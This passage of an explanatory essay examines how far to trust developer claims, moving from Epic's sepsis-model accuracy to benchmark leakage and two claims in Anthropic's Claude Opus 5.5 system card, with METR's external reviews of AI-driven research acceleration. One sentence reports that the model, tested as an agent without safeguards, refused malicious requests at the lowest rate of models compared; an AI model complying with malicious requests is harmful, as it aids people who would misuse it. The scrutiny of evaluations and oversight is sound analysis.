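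These AUROCs still come from an easier test than the 2021 test of v1, which covered only hospitalized patients. The new study included everyone seen in the emergency department. At MetroHealth, half of the patients without sepsis had left within about five hours, and such patients are easy to score lower than someone who will spend a week in hospital. Even ESM v1 reached 0.84 at one of the four systems in the new study. The fairest evidence that Epic improved the model is that v2 outperformed v1 on the same patients, at every site and every threshold. At a sensitivity of 60%, v1's PPV was between 7% and 14%.

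The two systems with the highest AUROCs also had the most sepsis that began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suspect that v2 is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops during their stay. A hospital that mainly wants warnings about inpatients should therefore expect results closer to Michigan's, or worse.

The excluded cases were patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard v2's scores at that stage because they are unreliable, and the researchers followed this advice. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%, and 54% of Emory's. It may be unfair to fault a warning system for missing sepsis in the first hour, but hospitals should know that the 60% figure leaves out nearly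 a third of Michigan's cases.

All four systems had also refitted v2 to their own past patients, so the result supports Epic's claim only for hospitals that do the same. Gulati and colleagues examined the effect of refitting on heart models. They found that 91% of the models they checked were potentially harmful at some plausible threshold, meaning that using the model to choose whom to treat could lead to worse decisions than treating everyone or no one. Refitting the models to the new patients reduced that to 48%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the team refitted and tested each model on the same patients.

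The alerts were live during the study, which might have made v2 look more accurate. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the criteria for a sepsis case. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals adopted v2, and the hospitals had already been using v1's alerts.

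Even so, most alerts were false. A PPV of 13% to 26% means about three to seven false alarms for each true one. That is consistent with Epic's AUROC, so a hospital could be disappointed with what it bought even though the vendor's figure was accurate.

### Rerunning tests of frontier models

An outside test of a sepsis model always involves new patients, but outsiders who rerun a frontier model's benchmark generally use the same questions the developer used. If they get the same result, that confirms the developer reported it correctly, but it is weak evidence that the model will do as well on other work.

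Some developers' figures have passed this narrower check, including OpenAI's figure for how well its HealthBench grader agrees with physicians. Figures changed much more when outsiders altered the test, as ARC Prize did with Astra's harness and METR did by asking maintainers to judge SWE-bench patches. But people tend to publish such comparisons because they have a reason to look, so we can't use them to estimate how often developers' figures hold up.

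Amin (2026) notes in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that most frontier scores come from the developers' own reports, and that independent verification follows weeks to months after release. The paper collects scores for 34 models that ten developers released between June 2024 and March 2026. Amin did not run any of the tests, so the collection can't show how accurate the developers' scores were.

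It can show why one self-reported score is poor support for another. Amin compared each model's score on SWE-bench Verified with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and fitted a line:

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on SWE-bench, from which the line predicts about 88 on GPQA. Its reported GPQA score was 91.3. This closeness does little to confirm the reported score, because individual models can be 16 points above or below the line before they count as unusual. A developer could therefore overstate a score by 10 points without standing out. If many developers overstated both scores by similar amounts, the line would shift too, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

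### When the outside score is too low

When an independent score is lower than the developer's, the independent score may be the wrong one, most often because the outside tester did not get the model's best performance. Amin gives an example in which the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, ran at two levels of computing effort. At the higher level, its GPQA score rose by 7.8 points relative to what its SWE-bench score would predict. An outsider who used the standard level to check a score from the higher one might conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated. An outside score can also be too low because the harness discards the model's reasoning, the provider has substituted a weaker version of the model, or the grader rejects correct answers.

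A reader deciding which figure to believe can look for tests that change one thing at a time. An outsider should first repeat the developer's test with the developer's settings. If the result matches, any later difference comes from whatever the outsider changed next. If it doesn't match, the two sides should compare model versions, budgets and individual answers before either accuses the other of an error. ARC Prize's two sets of results for Astra are useful because they show how much of the score depended on the harness.

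### How much to take off

For a medical model, the reviews suggest a rough starting point. If a model is likely to lose a share d of its skill above guessing, then

expected AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − d) × (claimed AUROC − 0.5)

Applying the median loss of 11% lowers Epic's range for v1 from 0.76–0.83 to 0.73–0.79. The Colorado hospitals got 0.73, so the discounted range would have given them a good estimate. A quarter of tests found losses above 32%. A 32% loss lowers the v1 range to 0.68–0.72, which is still above Michigan's 0.63. For v2, the median loss lowers Epic's range from 0.83–0.86 to 0.79–0.82, and all six health systems did at least that well.

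The same discount would therefore have been too small for v1 at Michigan and unnecessary for v2. A hospital could have done better by looking at how Epic tested each version. Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis was a reason to doubt v1's figure, and dropping them was a reason to trust v2's figure more. The discount is best kept for cases where the developer says too little about its test to judge it. A hospital unlike the developer's sites should assume a loss of at least 17%, the figure for distantly related patients.

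There is no good basis for applying these percentages to frontier models. They come from models that estimate a patient's risk, mostly with simple equations, and they measure the effect of moving to new patients. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model is testing it on new questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when a set of programming tasks was modified, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 18% of its original score and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 19%. These losses resemble the loss in distantly related patients, but two models are far too few to establish a rule, and the modified tasks may have been harder.

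A customer who will use a model with the developer's own tools, on work much like the benchmark, has little reason to lower a score that an outsider has reproduced. Someone with different software or different work needs to test the model on a sample of that work, as Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to do with their own patients, because subtracting a percentage won't correct the score. In tests for dangerous capabilities, where failing to draw out a model's full abilities makes scores too low, a cautious reader should assume that the model can do somewhat more than the developer found.

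## Two claims from one system card, judged step by step

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it reported that the model scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also reported in the system card that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development work. A higher benchmark score helps sell the model, while a smaller speedup is more reassuring, so the first result might be overstated and the second understated.

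### The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0 measures how well a model completes complex, multi-step professional tasks on a command line, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A command line is a window in which people control a computer by typing instructions. Hidden tests check the model's work, but as with SWE-bench, passing them doesn't guarantee that the result will satisfy the person who uses it.

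Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5* compares the 66.4% with 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and calls the gap "8.5% higher efficiency". The gap is 8.5 percentage points, and it measures how much of the test each model completed, not how efficiently it worked.

The main leakage risk is that a model has memorized the test rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found signs of this in another company's model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks. That isn't evidence against Opus 5.5, but nine tasks account for 14 points, so if one model had memorized the rules for that many tasks and the other for none, that could explain the whole lead.

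The lead could also be due to chance. If the benchmark has 63 tasks, 8.5 points amounts to five or six of them. If each model had one attempt at each task and Astra solved as few as two that Opus 5.5 failed, the lead would not be statistically significant on a standard test. The real calculation must be more complicated, because 66.4% of 63 is 41.8, not a whole number of tasks. The score may be an average over several attempts, include partial credit or cover a different number of tasks. Repeated attempts would make each model's score steadier, but the lead could still depend on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

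The set-up could matter more than either of these. Changing the harness moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 35 points, and a far smaller effect would erase an 8.5-point lead. Readers therefore need to know each model's harness, effort setting and number of attempts. They also need to know whether Anthropic ran Astra itself or took the 57.9% from someone else, because a company is likely to know how to get the best out of its own model but may not know how to do that with a competitor's.

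The effort setting also affects the price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model costs 40% less to run than Claude Opus 5 on typical workloads. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) points out that this saving holds at the default effort, and that the model costs more at maximum effort. If the 66.4% came from maximum effort, a customer can't get both that score and that saving.

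Outsiders don't need Anthropic's permission to test a public model, but the public model comes with restrictions that could lower an outside score. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an outsider's result on such a task might be the older model's. Anthropic also stops newer API accounts from editing the model's earlier context, to make the model harder to copy. (An API lets other software use the model.) That restriction could interfere with a harness that rewrites the record of a long task to save space.

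An error that raised Anthropic's score or lowered Astra's would benefit Anthropic, which calls Opus 5.5 "the new leading model". But the published comparisons don't all favor Opus 5.5. Business Today notes that Astra did better on a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1.

Artificial Analysis, the company that ranks AI models, got 60% when it ran Astra itself. Using that figure instead of Anthropic's 57.9% shrinks Opus 5.5's lead from 8.5 points to 6.4. The two Astra figures differ by about one task in 63, which is no reason to suspect that Anthropic treated Astra unfairly. The difference also doesn't show whether 66.4% is right for Opus 5.5. According to Digital Matters, Opus 5.5 ranks first on Artificial Analysis's overall index, which is better support for Anthropic's model. But the index combines several kinds of work, so a model could lead it without being the best on a command line.

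### What "no sustained doubling" means

The second claim comes from the tests that Anthropic runs under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, the risks from new models will grow faster, and safety work will have less time to catch up.

In the card's summary, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". It adds that its own measurements show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops models. That second statement could still be true if research had sped up by 1.9 times. The pace could also have tripled for two months, which might not count as sustained, or doubled partly because of new ideas from people, which would not be attributable to AI. Or AI could have doubled the pace while the measurements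 were too imprecise to show it.

The passage doesn't estimate the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the card put it at 1.5 times or more. That is compatible with the summary, but someone who read only the summary could easily take "no doubling" to mean that little had changed.

Anthropic's best-known measure of the pace is the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. To estimate acceleration, an analyst picks a date and compares the growth on either side of it:

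acceleration = (points gained per year after the date) / (points gained per year before it)

If the index rose by 10 points a year before the date and by 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9×.

The choice of date can decide whether the result exceeds 2×. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the ratio ranged from 1.86× to 4.28× depending on the date chosen. Anthropic still concluded at the time that AI was not responsible for the acceleration. It said it could trace the gains to advances by human researchers, and that early reports of large gains from AI had not held up when it investigated. Outsiders can't check either point without the company's records. Anthropic also noted that a model's score on the index reflects the tools its builders had while they were making it. That is a fair objection to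 blaming Mythos Preview for the acceleration, but it also means that a speed-up will begin before it appears in the index.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that a gain of about 4× in staff productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by 4×. Simple arithmetic supports this. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

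If two-thirds of the work goes four times as fast, the whole goes twice as fast. If the same two-thirds goes twelve times as fast, the whole goes only 2.6 times as fast, because the remaining third, which might be waiting for experiments to finish, now takes most of the time. However fast the two-thirds gets, the whole can't go more than three times as fast.

If newer models had seen more of the benchmark answers than older ones, the index would rise faster than their real ability and overstate how much Anthropic's research had accelerated. Contamination would therefore bias the result against the reassuring finding. Leaving out unreleased models would bias it toward that finding, because the company's newest and strongest models often haven't been released.

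Anthropic has a reason to prefer a low estimate, since a high one would suggest that it needs stronger precautions. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it might have liked investors to hear that its research was speeding up. The card's summary also reports some unflattering results. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

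### METR's ten days with the model

METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and the system card includes METR's summary. METR asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

METR had API access for ten business days, half the time the EU's code of practice gives as appropriate for most evaluations. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. These terms were somewhat better than those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

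One of the five test tasks was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It gives some idea of how well AI does research when there is a clear target. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, and METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% reduction costs $2,500 of human work. When METR gave earlier models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast version, Claude Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. By METR's estimate, people would have achieved about 4% for that money. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

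Tests like these can show what a model contributes to a well-defined problem, but not how fast a whole company is improving, because that depends on its staff, its computers and how it uses its models.

Anthropic reports in the card's summary that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", which is a weak claim. METR called its evaluation preliminary and wrote that it was not meant to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The outside testing suggests that nothing obvious contradicted Anthropic, but it doesn't confirm that the speed-up was below 2×.

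METR has been willing to reject Anthropic's reasoning on this subject. Earlier in 2026, with access to non-public material from Anthropic, it reviewed the company's argument that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

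### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

The strongest independent evidence came six weeks after the card. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 staff members. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3× or 3×.

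The acceleration since October 2025 was 1.9× on the AECI alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. The system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7×. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October, so some of this evidence may not have existed when Anthropic wrote the Opus 5.5 card.

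METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considered that number very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1× to 2×, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8×. Anthropic's September statement could therefore be literally true, but 1.8× is so close to 2×, and the estimate so imprecise, that the statement is no longer very reassuring.

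Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. thezvi quotes her as saying that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration." She described the investigation as her colleagues' work.

METR's interval also shows how hard it would be to prove a doubling. Its lower end, 1.5×, is about four-fifths of the 1.9× estimate. At that proportion, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5× before the whole interval lay above 2×. Anthropic may not require that much proof, but readers should know what standard it applies before they treat a lack of proof as good news.

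METR's figure may be too high. Infobae reports that METR itself warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Staff surveys add little evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools in early 2026, the median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4× and 2×, and METR doubted even these smaller estimates.

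The investigation does support the other half of Anthropic's statement, that the model was far from replacing its researchers. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that its findings depended on redacted material but could not show readers that material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged, "We redacted a lot," and argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That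 is a sensible reason to withhold the methods behind the speed-up, but a weaker reason to withhold an estimate of its size.

### The answers side by side

| Check | 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No sustained doubling due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| What outcome was scored? | Command-line tasks, checked by hidden tests | The pace of model development, and how much of the change AI caused |
| What could have leaked? | Test rules in the training data, which would raise the score | Benchmark answers, which would make the acceleration look larger |
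| Which metric and set-up? | A percentage that depends on harness, effort and attempts | A ratio that depends on the dates compared and the models included |
| Who could check, and on what terms? | Any customer, but Anthropic reroutes most security tasks to an older model | METR, first with API access for ten business days, then with internal data that Anthropic could redact |
| Which error would suit Anthropic? | A score that is too high | An estimate that is too low |
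| What independent results exist? | First place for Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's broader index, and 60% for Astra on this benchmark | An acceleration of 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×), most of it probably due to AI |

### How far to rely on each claim

The **Terminal-Bench 4.0** score is reasonable evidence that Opus 5.5 is among the strongest models for command-line work, because Artificial Analysis also ranks the model highly. It is not good evidence that Opus 5.5 will complete two-thirds of a particular customer's command-line tasks, or that it would keep its lead over Astra in different software. A company choosing between the two should try both on some of its own tasks, at the effort setting it intends to pay for.

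The most useful disclosure would be task-by-task results for both models, run in the same harness with the same number of attempts. Readers could then see whether the lead came from many tasks or a few, and check the tasks that decided it for signs of memorized rules.

The verdict on Anthropic's claim of no sustained doubling is "wait". The claim may have been accurate in September, but METR's later estimate is too close to 2× for it to be reassuring now. The claim that AI was not yet replacing Anthropic's researchers is better supported, at least as a description of autumn 2026, but it could quickly go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

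This judgment would change most if Anthropic published its own estimate, with a margin of error, of how much AI, including unreleased models, has accelerated its work. If the whole range were well below 2×, the September finding would deserve much more trust. In his November reply, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress inside the company and on where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.
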